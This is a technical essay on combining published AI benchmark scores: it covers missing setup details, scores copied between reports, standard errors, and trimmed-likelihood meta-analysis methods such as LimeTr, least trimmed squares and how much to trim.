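The setup is harder to recover. *Evaluation Cards* requires only two fields for rerunning an ordinary benchmark, the temperature and the limit on output length. Yet 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (96.5%) lack at least one required field. The output limit is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Agent benchmarks also require a description of the evaluation plan and its limits, and none of the combinations has either. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer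 and an outside party reported scores. The outside parties' entries filled 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' entries filled none.

Some of these blanks probably arose during collection, because a program that copies a leaderboard's table will miss settings described on a separate methods page. The original publication is therefore worth checking. If the setting isn't there either, the right entry is "unknown", since filling in the harness's default would record a guess as data. A report with an unknown setup can still be used to estimate the typical score, but not the score under a fixed setup. Based only on the settings recorded in the database, nearly every report would be excluded from a fixed-setup estimate.

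Even a complete record of the settings may not explain why two scores differ. HELM's official record gives Pythia-6.9B, an early open model, a score of zero on a synthetic reasoning test, while Batzner and colleagues got a low but non-zero score with the same questions and settings. In the official run, every answer began with a line break, which HELM was set to treat as the end of the answer, so the scorer received only empty text. The official run went through a hosting company, while the re-run used the model's weights directly. Batzner and colleagues could work this out only because HELM had kept the raw outputs.

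### Tracing copied scores to their origin

Technical reports usually compare a new model with older ones, and the older models' scores often come from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports for open-weight models. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, seven copied none, and the remaining 11 were coded as not reporting this. Eight of the 40 re-ran the comparison models under one setup.

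Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each quotation they relied on appears in the report, but no person has checked how the models interpreted the reports. The first two models agreed about copying for 82% of the reports, so the count of 22 reports could be off by a few, but not by enough to make copying rare. The share of individual scores that are copies is unknown.

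A copied score adds no information about μ because nobody ran the model again. In the random-effects model, the copy has the same setup effect u_i and the same chance error e_i as the original. The weighted mean is calculated as if every score were an independent measurement, so if one score with a standard error of 2.0 points appears in three places, the formula gives a standard error of 2.0/√3, or about 1.2 points. The copies also lower the estimated between-report spread τ, and a trimmed fit tends to keep them because they agree perfectly.

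Footnotes and citations often show whether two reports give the score from the same run. Where they don't, identical scores are evidence that they do, though rounding weakens it. Suppose two separate runs on the same 500 questions would disagree on 8% of them, with neither run better on average. Their scores would typically differ by about 1.3 points, and they would have the same number of correct answers about 6% of the time. If the scores were rounded to whole percentages, they would match by chance roughly 30% of the time. Exact matches in the number of correct answers on three such benchmarks would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times, so comparing all of a model's scores gives much stronger evidence than comparing one. However, two evaluators who run the same open model at temperature zero with the same software can legitimately get identical results.

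Once the origin of a copied score is clear, the analyst keeps one entry, with the origin's setup details, and removes the rest. If two identical scores may be copies, the analyst can run the analysis with both and then with only one to see whether the result changes. Separate runs by one organisation should stay in because they provide real information about chance error. The analyst should mark them as a group, though, because they share that organisation's harness and any fault in it.

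Databases can also introduce duplicates. Every Eval Ever collects scores from both leaderboards and aggregators such as LLM Stats, so it can record the same score more than once. Its validator warns about likely duplicates but accepts them, and Batzner and colleagues leave it to the analyst to remove them. Their plan for corrections also keeps the old record and adds a pointer to the new one, so a download would include both unless the analyst filters out the old one.

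### Putting scores on one scale

Some conversions are trivial, such as when one source reports 0.684 and another 68.4%, or one reports accuracy and another the error rate. Every Eval Ever stores each metric's range and direction so that these conversions can be made. Summary rows also need to be removed. HELM's record for GPT-4o, for example, lists a mean score alongside the five benchmark scores it is computed from.

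Other scores share a name without sharing a definition. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues computed it for Llama-2-7B on the same text with two programs and got 5.47 from one and 8.79 from the other. The model's total error was identical, but one program averaged it over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and the other over whole words. An exact conversion exists here:

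word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(tokens / words).

The two Llama figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word. The corresponding figures for OPT-6.7B, another open model, are 10.86 and 12.29, which imply 1.05. Models split text differently, so the correction differs by model, and subtracting a constant from one program's scores would not work.

Scores computed in different ways usually can't be converted from one to the other by a formula. For example, you need the question-level results to convert a pass rate on the first attempt into a pass rate over five attempts. If those results aren't available, the two rates belong in separate analyses.

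The random-effects model assumes symmetric errors, which is a poor assumption for scores close to 0% or 100%, since a score of 97% can fall much further than it can rise. The usual remedy is to analyse ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, with a standard error of 1 / √(n p (1 − p)), and then convert the pooled result back to a percentage.

### Attaching standard errors

If a report prints a standard error, the analyst needs to know which sources of random variation it covers. If it prints a 95% interval instead, dividing the interval's half-width by 1.96 gives the standard error. If it prints neither, the analyst can estimate the standard error with Miller's formula, using only the score and the number of questions the evaluator actually ran.

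With question-level results from two comparable runs, it is possible to separate the formula's two kinds of luck, in the choice of questions and in the model's answers. Let d be the share of questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. The formula's variance then splits exactly:

p(1 − p)/n = d/(2n) + (p(1 − p) − d/2)/n.

The first term on the right is the variance from the model's answers, and the second is the variance from the choice of questions. On WikiFact, a fact-recall test that HELM runs at temperature 1, about 92% of the official and re-run scores agreed, which suggests a d of roughly 0.08. This estimate is rough because the official data kept one answer per question and the re-run kept five.

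With that value, a model that scores 78% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points from the answers and 2.6 from the questions, which combine to the familiar 2.9. If four evaluators each ran the model once under equivalent setups, pooling their scores would halve the 1.4 to 0.7 but wouldn't change the 2.6, because all four used the same questions. The pooled score would then have a standard error of 0.7 points as an estimate of accuracy on these questions, and 2.7 as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions in general. An analyst who enters 2.9 for each report and treats the reports as independent gets 1.5, which is too large for the first estimate and too small for the second.

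It is cleaner to use the answer variance for each s_i and, if the claim is about questions in general, to add the question variance once after pooling. Without question-level data, the full formula gives an upper limit on the answer variance, unless a judge model adds its own variation.

The table shows all the steps applied to invented data representing eight published entries for one model on a 500-question benchmark. For simplicity, its standard errors come from the full formula.

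| Published entry | What the analyst finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report, 71.2% | Own run, 500 questions | Keep 71.2, standard error 2.0 |
| Benchmark owner's leaderboard, 0.684 | Own run, printed as a fraction | Keep 68.4, standard error 2.1 |
| Rival's technical report, 71.2% | A footnote cites the developer | Remove as a copy |
| Aggregator website, 71% | Links to the developer's report | Remove as a rounded copy |
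| Database record, 68.4% | Collected from the leaderboard | Remove as a duplicate |
| Academic paper, 30.4% | Own run, printed as an error rate | Keep 69.6, standard error 2.1 |
| Second academic paper, 74.0% | Own run on 100 of the questions | Keep 74.0, standard error 4.4 |
| Third academic paper, 63.5% | Earlier version of the benchmark | Discard |

Four of the eight entries survive. The developer's 71.2 appeared three times in the original list, which made it look like the consensus.

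### How many reports are left to pool

In practice, few pairs of model and benchmark have even four reports. In the *Evaluation Cards* data of June 2026, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs have scores from only one party, which leaves about 900 with scores from more than one.

*Evaluation Cards* gives two very different figures for how often the parties disagree. Both rest on the same test, which flags a disagreement when

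(highest score − lowest score) / (length of the metric's scale) > 0.05.

Two percentage scores disagree if they differ by more than 5 points. By one count, 7.2% of the pairs with scores from several parties contain a disagreement. By the other, 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) do. Each group contains the scores that at least two organisations reported for the same model, benchmark and metric.

The 7.2% and 51.9% figures have different denominators, although the paper's appendix calls them equivalent. The 7.2% is a share of about 900 pairs, or about 65 pairs. The 181 groups cover at most 181 pairs, because each group belongs to a single pair. In the remaining pairs, at least about 700, two parties reported on the same benchmark but have no scored metric in common, either because they used different metrics or because the software failed to match the names. The 7.2% figure counts these pairs as having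 no disagreement, even though their scores could not be compared. Among the pairs that allow a comparison, at least 36% (65 of 181) contain a disagreement. For an analyst who has two scores on the same metric, 51.9% is the relevant figure.

The count of disagreements is still rough. The 5-point threshold ignores chance, so two sound runs on GPQA-Diamond can differ by more than that, while a 4-point gap on MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions is nearly seven standard errors but counts as agreement. Matching scores to the wrong benchmark inflates the count. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, range from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. *Evaluation Cards* attributes this gap to differences in setup, but benchmark names were matched correctly only 77% of the time, so the lower score could belong to another benchmark. Copying has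 the opposite effect, since some of the 87 groups that agree may contain a single measurement printed twice.

For trimming, the number of parties that report a score matters more than how often they disagree. With only two reports, either one fits perfectly once the other is trimmed, so trimming within a single pair of model and benchmark needs at least three independent reports. If each party counts once, at least 98.2% of pairs have too few. Several runs by one party would allow a trimmed fit, but that fit could not detect a fault shared by all the runs.

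Coverage is only slightly better for popular models. GPT-5 has 213 results from 19 organisations across 118 benchmarks, an average of fewer than two per benchmark. Even on MMLU-Pro, which is unusually well covered, only 166 of 401 models have scores from two or more organisations. Agent benchmarks, where scaffolds matter most, have the largest share of results reported only by the developer, at 15.1%.

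The database is incomplete, and searching by hand for one prominent model will often turn up more reports. The party count may also miss some independent measurements. In the full Every Eval Ever database, 71% of runs name alphaXiv, a website built around preprints, as their source. Many of those scores presumably come from different research groups, but a count by organisation would treat them as one party. Correcting either problem is unlikely to give most pairs three independent reports. So in practice, an analyst who wants to trim has to fit many models or benchmarks together, so that a lone report can be compared with the model's other scores and the benchmark's other results.

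## How the trimmed-likelihood estimator works

Even with ten reports instead of three, bad reports can inflate the between-report spread τ so much that they no longer look unusual. In an invented example, ten reports give one model scores of 75, 76, 77, 78, 78, 79, 80, 81, 60 and 60 on the same benchmark. Each score has a standard error of 2.9 points, the figure for a single run on GPQA-Diamond by a model near 78%. Eight of the reports agree, and the two 60s come from evaluators who used the same faulty provider.

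Because the standard errors are equal, the random-effects mean is the plain average, 74.4. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² is then the sample variance of the scores minus the chance variance, 60.7 − 8.4 = 52.3, so τ is 7.2 points. Without the 60s, the mean is 78.0 and τ is 0, because the other eight scores vary less than expected from chance alone.

Fitting all ten reports and then deleting any that lie more than two standard deviations from the mean would keep both reports in the 60s. They are 14.4 points below the mean, but with τ at 7.2, the model's standard deviation for a report is √(2.9² + 7.2²), or 7.8 points, which puts them only 1.8 standard deviations out. When the model is fitted without them, they are 6.2 standard deviations below the mean.

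A group of outliers can pull the average and the estimated spread so far towards itself that it no longer stands out. Statisticians call this masking. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) gives an industrial example with 677 metal parts for television sets, each measured in nine ways. Ordinary distances from the average showed a few isolated outliers, but distances from a robust fit showed a group of deviating parts between numbers 491 and 565 in the production sequence.

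### Least trimmed squares

The statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed least trimmed squares in 1984 to get round masking in regression. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of all squared residuals, where a residual r_i is the gap between an observation and its fitted value. Least trimmed squares puts the squared residuals in order, from r²₍₁₎ (the smallest) to r²₍ₙ₎, and minimises the sum of the h smallest:

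r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎.

This is equivalent to fitting every subset of h observations by ordinary least squares and keeping the subset with the smallest sum of squared residuals. If the only coefficient is a common mean and h is 8, the best subset of the ten scores is the eight from 75 to 81, with a sum of 28. The best subset that contains one of the 60s has a sum of 288. The outliers don't distort the fit used to identify them, because the search includes fits that leave them out.

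The usual measure of this protection is the breakdown point, the share of arbitrarily bad data at which an estimate can move without limit. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) explains that one bad value can move an average any distance, so the breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, while the median holds until about half the data are bad. For least trimmed squares, the breakdown point is roughly (n − h)/n, up to a maximum of about 50%. If h is 8 and there are 10 reports, two bad reports cannot move the estimate without limit, but three can, because at least one of them must be kept. Percentage scores range from 0 to 100, so for benchmark reports "without limit" means as far as the scale allows.

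Trimming also has a justification in probability. According to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), least trimmed squares is the maximum-likelihood estimator if the good observations have normal errors and every outlier's error is more extreme than all the good ones. If the analyst also knows the right h, the estimate behaves almost as if the analyst had known in advance which observations were good. Some benchmark faults produce outliers of this kind, such as the 0.3% that GPT-5.4 scored on SecEval because every request failed. But a provider fault that lowers a model's score by two points leaves it in the middle of the good scores, where trimming can't find it.

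### From squared residuals to likelihoods

Least trimmed squares treats all observations as equally precise and has no between-report spread. Replacing the squared residual with a likelihood lifts both restrictions. In the random-effects model, report i has a total variance of s_i² + τ², and its contribution to the fit is

f_i(μ, τ) = (y_i − μ)² / (2(s_i² + τ²)) + ½ ln(s_i² + τ²).

f_i is the negative logarithm of the report's probability density, apart from a constant, so a small f_i means that the report fits well. The first term grows with the report's distance from the mean. The second term penalizes variance. Without it, the fit could make every residual look small by increasing τ.

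Minimising the sum of the f_i over μ and τ gives the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. For the ten reports, this fit has the same mean as the method of moments, 74.4, but a τ of 6.8 instead of 7.2, because it divides the sum of squared deviations by ten rather than nine.

The trimmed likelihood sums only the h smallest contributions. In *Breakdown Point and Computation of Trimmed Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models*, Neykov and Müller developed its theory and a fast way to compute it for a broad family of regression models. Least trimmed squares is the special case with normal errors of equal variance. The family also includes logistic regression, which models counts of successes and failures, such as benchmark scores.

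One of their examples illustrates breakdown with vaccination results for nine groups of people, of which the trimmed fit keeps eight. Neykov and Müller replaced one group with a false record of no successes in u vaccinations and increased u from 10 to 1,000. The average shift in the ordinary coefficients grew from 0.15 to 1.11, while the shift in the trimmed coefficients stayed at 0.07. With a second false group, the shift in the trimmed coefficients also grew, from 0.07 to 0.67.

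For normal, logistic and log-linear regression, Neykov and Müller give the breakdown point as

min(n − h + 1, h − N) / n.

Here N is the largest number of observations whose fitted values can stay the same when the coefficients change. With a single common mean, changing the mean changes every fitted value, so N is 0 and the breakdown point for the ten reports is 3/10.

N matters much more when an analyst fits many models together. Suppose 100 reports cover many AI models, each with its own coefficient, and one model has only three reports. Changing that model's coefficient does not affect the other 97 fitted values, so N is at least 97. The highest breakdown point any choice of h can achieve is then 2/100. Two bad reports can therefore ruin the estimate for that model, however many reports the analyst trims. Trimming 20 of the 100 could also discard all three of the model's reports and leave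 it with no estimate.

These results don't cover a model in which τ is also estimated, but a short argument extends them to the common mean. Suppose that h is more than half of n, and that at most n − h reports are bad. Then at least one available subset contains only good reports, and its total doesn't depend on the bad ones. Any subset with a bad report at distance R from the good ones also contains a good report, so μ is at least R/2 away from one of the two. That report contributes at least ½ + ln(R/2), whatever τ is, and each of the others contributes at least ln s_i. The total therefore grows with R, and beyond some distance the fit excludes the bad report. However, the total grows only logarithmically, because τ can increase to fit an outlier, so the protection may be weak against moderately bad reports.

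### Which reports the fit discards first

A trimmed fit discards the reports with the largest f_i, which are not necessarily those with the largest standardized residuals (the distance from the mean divided by the report's standard deviation). For given values of μ and τ, if a kept report had a larger f_i than a discarded one, swapping the two would lower the sum. The best fit therefore keeps the reports with the h smallest f_i, and this ranking depends on the penalty for variance as well as the standardized residual.

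When τ is 0, a report 5 points from the mean with a standard error of 5 contributes 0.5 + ln 5 = 2.11, and a report 2 points from the mean with a standard error of 1 contributes 2 + ln 1 = 2.00. The fit discards the first report before the second, although the first is only one standard error from the mean and the second is two. Rewriting percentages as fractions doesn't change this order, because it lowers every contribution by ln 100.

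For benchmark reports, the rule puts evaluators who ran only some of the questions at a disadvantage. In the earlier example with eight published entries, four remained after preparation: 71.2, 68.4 and 69.6 with standard errors of about 2, and 74.0 with a standard error of 4.4, from a paper that used 100 of the 500 questions. A fit that trims one report discards the 74.0. It would have discarded that report even if the score had been exactly 70.0, next to the pooled mean, because ln 4.4 alone exceeds the full contribution of any other report.

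Trimming an imprecise report discards little information, because its weight was small, but it uses up one of the allotted trims. An analyst who trims two reports expecting to remove two faulty ones may instead lose two sound small studies and keep a precise report with a moderate fault. This risk is greatest when τ is small and the standard errors differ widely. As τ grows, the total variances become nearly equal, and the ranking approaches one based only on distance from the mean.

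The rule also tends to trim reports whose stated errors are too small. In an analysis of smoking and lung cancer with 199 data points, Zheng and colleagues found that trimming 10% removed some points only moderately far from the fitted curve, because their reported standard deviations were very small. The rule could likewise trim a benchmark report whose stated error covers only the variation between repeated runs, if the other reports use the full formula. Putting all standard errors on the same basis before the fit prevents this.

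### Removing one report from a mixed-effects model

Zheng and colleagues write the choice of reports as a set of weights. Each report gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to h. If each report has its own independent deviation u_i, the task is to minimise

Σ w_i f_i(μ, τ), subject to Σ w_i = h and 0 ≤ w_i ≤ 1.

For fixed μ and τ, the best weights are 1 for the h smallest contributions and 0 for the rest, so this weighted form is equivalent to the trimmed likelihood. Zheng and colleagues gave this form in a January 2020 version of their paper, for discarding whole groups of observations. A zero weight removes both a report's residual and its variance penalty. If it removed only the residual, the discarded reports would still lower the estimate of τ, because the fit would divide the squared deviations of h reports by n.

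The simple product no longer works when several reports share a deviation, as four runs by one organisation with one harness would. Their errors are correlated, and the likelihood of the group does not split into one term per report. Discarding a single run from such a group was the problem that Zheng and colleagues set out to solve. Their objective for a group is

½ rᵀ√W V⁻¹ √W r + ½ ln |V|, with V = √W ZΓZᵀ √W + Λ^w.

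The vector r contains the group's residuals, and W is the diagonal matrix of the group's weights. The matrix ZΓZᵀ contains the variance from shared deviations. Λ is the diagonal matrix of known error variances s_i², and Λ^w is Λ with each variance raised to the power of its weight.

In a group of two reports with full weights, V has s₁² + τ² and s₂² + τ² on its diagonal and τ² off the diagonal, because the reports share a deviation. If w₂ is then set to 0, the second residual is multiplied by √0 and the shared τ² by √(w₁w₂), so both disappear. The second diagonal entry becomes 0 × τ² + (s₂²)⁰, which is 1. Because the entries beside it are zeros, this 1 has no effect on the determinant |V|. The group then contributes exactly what the first report would contribute alone.

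At weights strictly between 0 and 1, the formula causes problems that depend on the units. For a single report, differentiating the residual part by its weight gives r² s^(2w)(1 − w ln s²) / (2V²). With a standard error of 2.9 percentage points and a weight of 0.8, the bracketed term is 1 − 0.8 × 2.13, which is negative. A downhill step would then raise the report's weight, and raise it more the further the report was from the mean. With scores written as fractions, the derivative has the right sign, but the formula reaches its lowest value at fractional weights, with the two 60s partly kept. LimeTr presumably computes its steps differently, because it found every outlier in a simulation with standard errors of 4, where the sign is also wrong. Anyone who programs the method from the printed formula should use the product form where each report has its own deviation.

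Instead of a common mean, the same framework can fit values that depend on covariates, such as the scaffold or the number of attempts, and the analyst can add constraints and prior information. For meta-analysis, Zheng and colleagues prove that a best fit exists for a given set of weights as long as the reported variances are positive and the model for the fitted values is reasonably regular. They don't give a breakdown point for the mixed-effects version in their theorems.

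### The fitting algorithm

LimeTr alternates between the parameters and the weights:

1. Hold the weights fixed and find the μ and τ that minimise the objective. A general-purpose solver, IPopt, does this.
2. Compute the gradient, which is how fast the objective would change with each weight. In the product form, the gradient for report i is simply f_i.
3. Subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, so that badly fitting reports lose the most.
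4. Project the result back onto the permitted weights. This means shifting all the weights by one common amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1, with the amount chosen to make them add up to h.
5. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

The second step computes the gradient with μ and τ held fixed, even though they will change when the weights do. This is valid because μ and τ are already optimal for the current weights, so small changes in them have no first-order effect on the objective.

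The table shows the product form applied to the ten reports, with h = 8. Every report starts with a weight of 0.8, and each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weights. Each row gives the fit for that row's weights, with τ estimated by maximum likelihood.

| Step | Weight of each 60 | Weights of the other eight | Mean | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 74.4 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 to 0.85 | 75.0 | 6.2 |
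| 2 | 0.48 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 75.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 76.9 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 78.0 | 0 |

The loop that kept weight on the 60s now removes it. As their weight falls, the mean moves away from them and τ shrinks, so their contributions grow and the next step removes more weight. Once their weight reaches zero, further rounds change nothing.

Neykov and Müller use a more abrupt procedure called a concentration step, or C-step, which fits the current h reports, computes f_i for all n, keeps the h reports with the smallest values, and refits. The sum of f_i over the kept reports never increases, because the new subset has the lowest possible sum under the old fit and refitting cannot raise it. Since the number of subsets is finite, the procedure must stop, and in their applications it took at most four or five steps. Starting from the mean of all ten scores, a single C-step finds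 the right eight.

### Why the starting point matters

Both procedures stop when no small change improves the fit, so they may miss the best fit. Zheng and colleagues claim only convergence to a stationary point, and Neykov and Müller warn that the objective has many local minima.

A second invented set shows that the procedure can miss the best fit. The scores are 60, 60, 60, 60, 75, 76, 77, 78, 79 and 80, again with standard errors of 2.9, and the estimator keeps six. The best fit keeps the six high scores, with a mean of 77.5, a τ of 0 and an objective of 7.4. If the procedure starts from a guess of 60, the six nearest scores are the four 60s, 75 and 76, whose mean is 65.2. The same six scores are nearest to 65.2, so the procedure stops there, with a τ of 6.7 and an objective of 14.9. By the breakdown formula, this estimator can withstand four bad reports out of ten, but the formula describes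 the best fit, which the procedure did not reach.

This gap between the estimator and the program is well known. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, Gómez and Mazumder, 2026) notes that finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for all cases. The popular fast methods can end far from the optimum, and a fit that is not optimal may lack the estimator's statistical guarantees. However, *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) proves that the alternating procedure has nearly the smallest possible worst-case error when only the outcomes are corrupted. For benchmark reports, this result would cover a wrong score but not a correct score filed under the wrong model or scaffold.

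The problem hardly arises for a single model and benchmark, because a computer can try every way of discarding reports. There are 45 ways to discard two reports from ten, and 593,775 ways to discard six from thirty. Neykov and Müller recommend this exhaustive search for small data sets. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to discard 20 reports from 100, so a pooled analysis of many models needs another approach.

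The standard approach is to apply C-steps to many random starting subsets and keep the result with the lowest objective. The subsets should be small. In the first ten-report example, a random set of eight has a 2% chance of containing neither of the 60s, while a random pair has a 62% chance. To save time, the program can run two C-steps from every start and continue with only the ten most promising, as Hubert and colleagues describe for a closely related estimator.

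Exact solvers for plain regression are improving. According to Meng and colleagues, earlier exact methods handled about 100 observations. Their own solver came within 1% of the optimum in a minute on simulated data with 5,000 observations and 20 coefficients. It solves a variant that adds a fixed penalty for each discarded observation instead of fixing h, and it has no term for between-report spread, so it would need further work before it could fit the random-effects model.

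Most users will reach LimeTr through mrtool, a Python package for meta-regression built on it. The setting inlier_pct is the share of reports to keep. It defaults to 1.0, so the package trims nothing unless the analyst lowers it. The setting x0 is the starting guess for the fit. IHME's *Chapter 3 MR-BRT*, a tutorial from the institute that developed the method, plants four bad points among 54, sets inlier_pct to 0.9, and uses the fitted weights in w_soln to see which points the fit discarded. Analysts should check those weights for benchmark reports too, and rerun the fit from several starting points. If two runs discard different reports, the one with the lower objective is the better fit, but the disagreement is a sign that the data support more than one interpretation.

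### The published simulation

Zheng and colleagues compared LimeTr with three meta-analysis packages that have some robust features, using 30 simulated data sets. Each data set had 10 studies with 10 observations each, scattered around a line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 5 as a covariate x ran from 0 to 10. The between-study spread was 6 and the standard error of each observation was 4. To contaminate each data set, they lowered 15 of its 100 observations, all with x between 6 and 10, by 30 plus a random amount. LimeTr kept 80% of the observations.

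| Package | Intercept (true value 0) | Slope (true value 5) | Between-study spread (true value 6) | Share of outliers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeTr | 0.61 | 4.95 | 4.86 | 100% |
| metafor | 10.92 | 0.03 | 35.4 | 68% |
| robumeta | 10.92 | 0.03 | 37.2 | 68% |
| metaplus | 10.92 | 0.03 | 35.1 | 68% |

LimeTr also discarded 6% of the good observations, the minimum possible because it had to discard 20 observations and only 15 were bad. Its estimate of the spread is too low and needs a correction, as is generally the case with trimming.

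The other packages gave almost the same result as a fit with no protection against outliers. The random part of each offset is the absolute value of a normal variable with a standard deviation of 80, so the average offset is about 94. Fifteen such offsets at the upper end of x lower an ordinary least-squares slope by about 5, which cancels the true slope.

This result counts less against these packages than it seems to, because they guard against other problems. Zheng and colleagues note that metafor and robumeta are robust in the sense that their uncertainty intervals allow for correlated observations within a study. The heavy-tailed random effects in metaplus can accommodate an outlying study, but not a few extreme measurements within otherwise sound studies, which is the kind of outlier the simulation included.

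The second comparison is fairer. It uses the same kind of data but treats the measurement error as unknown, so it can include two packages designed to handle outliers, robustlmm and heavy. The estimated slopes were 4.95 for LimeTr, 3.67 for robustlmm, 3.55 for heavy and 0.09 for lme4, which has no protection against outliers. Robustlmm and heavy both found at least 95% of the outliers. LimeTr still performed best, but by a much smaller margin, and it had the advantage of a trimming fraction set slightly above the true share of bad data.

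The planted outliers were also very large. The minimum offset was 7.5 standard errors and the average was more than 23. On GPQA-Diamond, where the standard error is 2.9 points, those would be errors of 22 and 68 points. Zheng and colleagues chose large outliers to make the effect of trimming visible, and they note that LimeTr's advantage grows with outlier size. Some benchmark faults are that large, but the 15-point gap between harnesses for LLaMA 65B on MMLU would be below the 22-point minimum. The median effect of answer extraction in the cybersecurity audit, 1.3 points, is smaller than one standard error. The simulation doesn't test how well LimeTr handles faults this small.

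## Choosing how much to trim and how to state the uncertainty

The estimator discards its full quota whether or not any report is bad. In the simulation by Zheng and colleagues, LimeTr had a quota of 20 but there were only 15 planted outliers, so it discarded five good observations. With a quota of 10, it would have kept at least five of the outliers. An analyst of published benchmark scores has to choose the fraction to trim without knowing how many reports are bad, and the stated uncertainty should allow for that.

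### Where the usual 10% comes from

The best-known application of the method is a series of health meta-analyses from IHME. In *The Burden of Proof studies*, Zheng, Afshin and colleagues (2022) rated the evidence for 180 risk-outcome pairs, such as smoking and lung cancer, from one to five stars. They trimmed 10% in every example. They call this figure a heuristic that balances the scarcity of data against the need for protection from outliers, and they list as one of the method's limitations that the user must choose the fraction.

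They give several reasons for trimming at about this level. It made their estimates more stable, and earlier numerical work with plentiful data had found that trimming did not reduce the quality of estimates even when there were no outliers. It also substantially reduced the number of pairs with signs of publication bias. This last reason is weak, because removing the worst-fitting points can make a lopsided set of studies look balanced without making it representative. In their analysis of vegetables and heart disease, seven of the eight discarded observations showed a stronger-than-average protective effect.

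*Challenges for Estimating the Global Prevalence of Micronutrient Deficiencies* (Hess, McLain and colleagues, 2021) says the analyst can choose the fraction of data to trim by model fit, by cross-validation (testing predictions on data left out of the fit), or by taking the lowest percentage that gives a stable mean. Even so, the 2019 round of the Global Burden of Disease study used 10%.

Comparing the trimmed likelihood's objective at different trimming fractions is a poor way to choose how much to trim, because the result depends on the units of the scores. When scores are written as percentages, every report in the earlier ten-report example adds a positive amount to the objective, so discarding more reports always appears to help. When the same scores are written as proportions, each good report adds a negative amount, so discarding it appears to hurt. Cross-validation avoids this problem,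 but its error measure also has to be robust because some of the held-out reports may be bad.

Trimming needs more caution in small data sets. Gil, Anderson and colleagues (2024) did not trim their four observations on stroke in *Health effects associated with chewing tobacco*, because outliers are hard to detect among fewer than ten. Hardly any pair of model and benchmark has ten independent reports, so the same rule would prevent trimming in nearly every analysis of a single pair. Rounding also matters in small sets. When Zheng and colleagues trimmed a nominal 10% from trials of vitamin A against diarrhoeal disease, the fit removed two of the 12 studies. The estimated reduction in risk fell from about 14% to 5%, and the between-study variance from 0.04 to almost zero.

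Other health researchers use the 10% figure in different ways. The protocol *Estimating the global health impact of gender-based violence and violence against children* fixes it in advance for every pair with enough data, while *Estimating effects of whole grain consumption on type 2 diabetes* trims 10% only as a sensitivity analysis. For benchmark scores, fixing the fraction in advance prevents an analyst from trying several and picking the one that puts a favoured model first.

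The amount of trimming can strengthen or weaken a conclusion. Zheng, Afshin and colleagues found that star ratings were generally lower without trimming. But according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Reassessing Risk of Meats, Sodas, and Trans Fats*, trimming in *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat* (2025) removed a 3% excess risk of heart disease from trans fats and cut the rating to one star.

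Published criticism of the Burden of Proof studies has mostly concerned matters other than trimming. *Concerns about the Burden of Proof studies* (Glenn, Gu and colleagues, 2023) objects to the width of the uncertainty intervals and the simplicity of the star ratings. *Burden of proof to attribute risk factor contributions* (Blakely and Howe) criticises the coding of study biases. *Unacceptable use of substandard metrics in policy decisions* (Stanton, 2024) lists automatic trimming among the method's steps but aims its statistical criticism at the constraints on the shape of risk curves and the checks for bias. The statistician David Spiegelhalter comes closest to criticising trimming in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to studies presenting a standardized approach*, where he notes that the process discards outlying results and says he is suspicious of "attempts to automate scientific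 understanding". None of this criticism tests the 10% figure, so its wide use is weak evidence that it suits benchmark reports.

### Following the estimate as the fraction grows

An analyst can refit the model at several trimming fractions and compare the results. The table shows these results for the ten invented reports, eight with scores between 75 and 81 and two with scores of 60. The last column is calculated as if the errors in different reports were independent.

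| Reports trimmed | Pooled score | Between-report spread τ | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 (10%) | 76.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 (20%) | 78.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 (30%) | 77.6 or 78.4 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 4 (40%) | 78.0 | 0 | 2.3 |

The customary 10% is the wrong choice here because it leaves one of the 60s in the fit, and the large τ of 5.2 is a sign of this. At 20%, τ falls sharply, and trimming more hardly changes the pooled score. Trimming 30% removes both 60s and either the 75 or the 81, which fit equally badly. Each of those two is only about one standard error from the mean, and ten clean reports will usually include at least one that far out. The rule of taking the lowest fraction with a stable mean would therefore select 20%.

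Where the path is flat, the pooled score doesn't depend on the exact trimming fraction, but it may still be wrong. If eight evaluators had used the faulty provider and two had not, the path would have flattened near 60. A flat path also doesn't show that trimming was needed, because clean, symmetric data give much the same mean at every fraction.

The path also covers only one order of removal, worst fit first. If the analyst discards the 80 and the 81 along with both 60s, the pooled score is 77.2 instead of 78.0, enough to change a close ranking. Broderick (2024) describes a check that looks for the small share of data whose removal would most change a conclusion. In one study, removing one of more than 16,500 data points reversed the sign of the effect.

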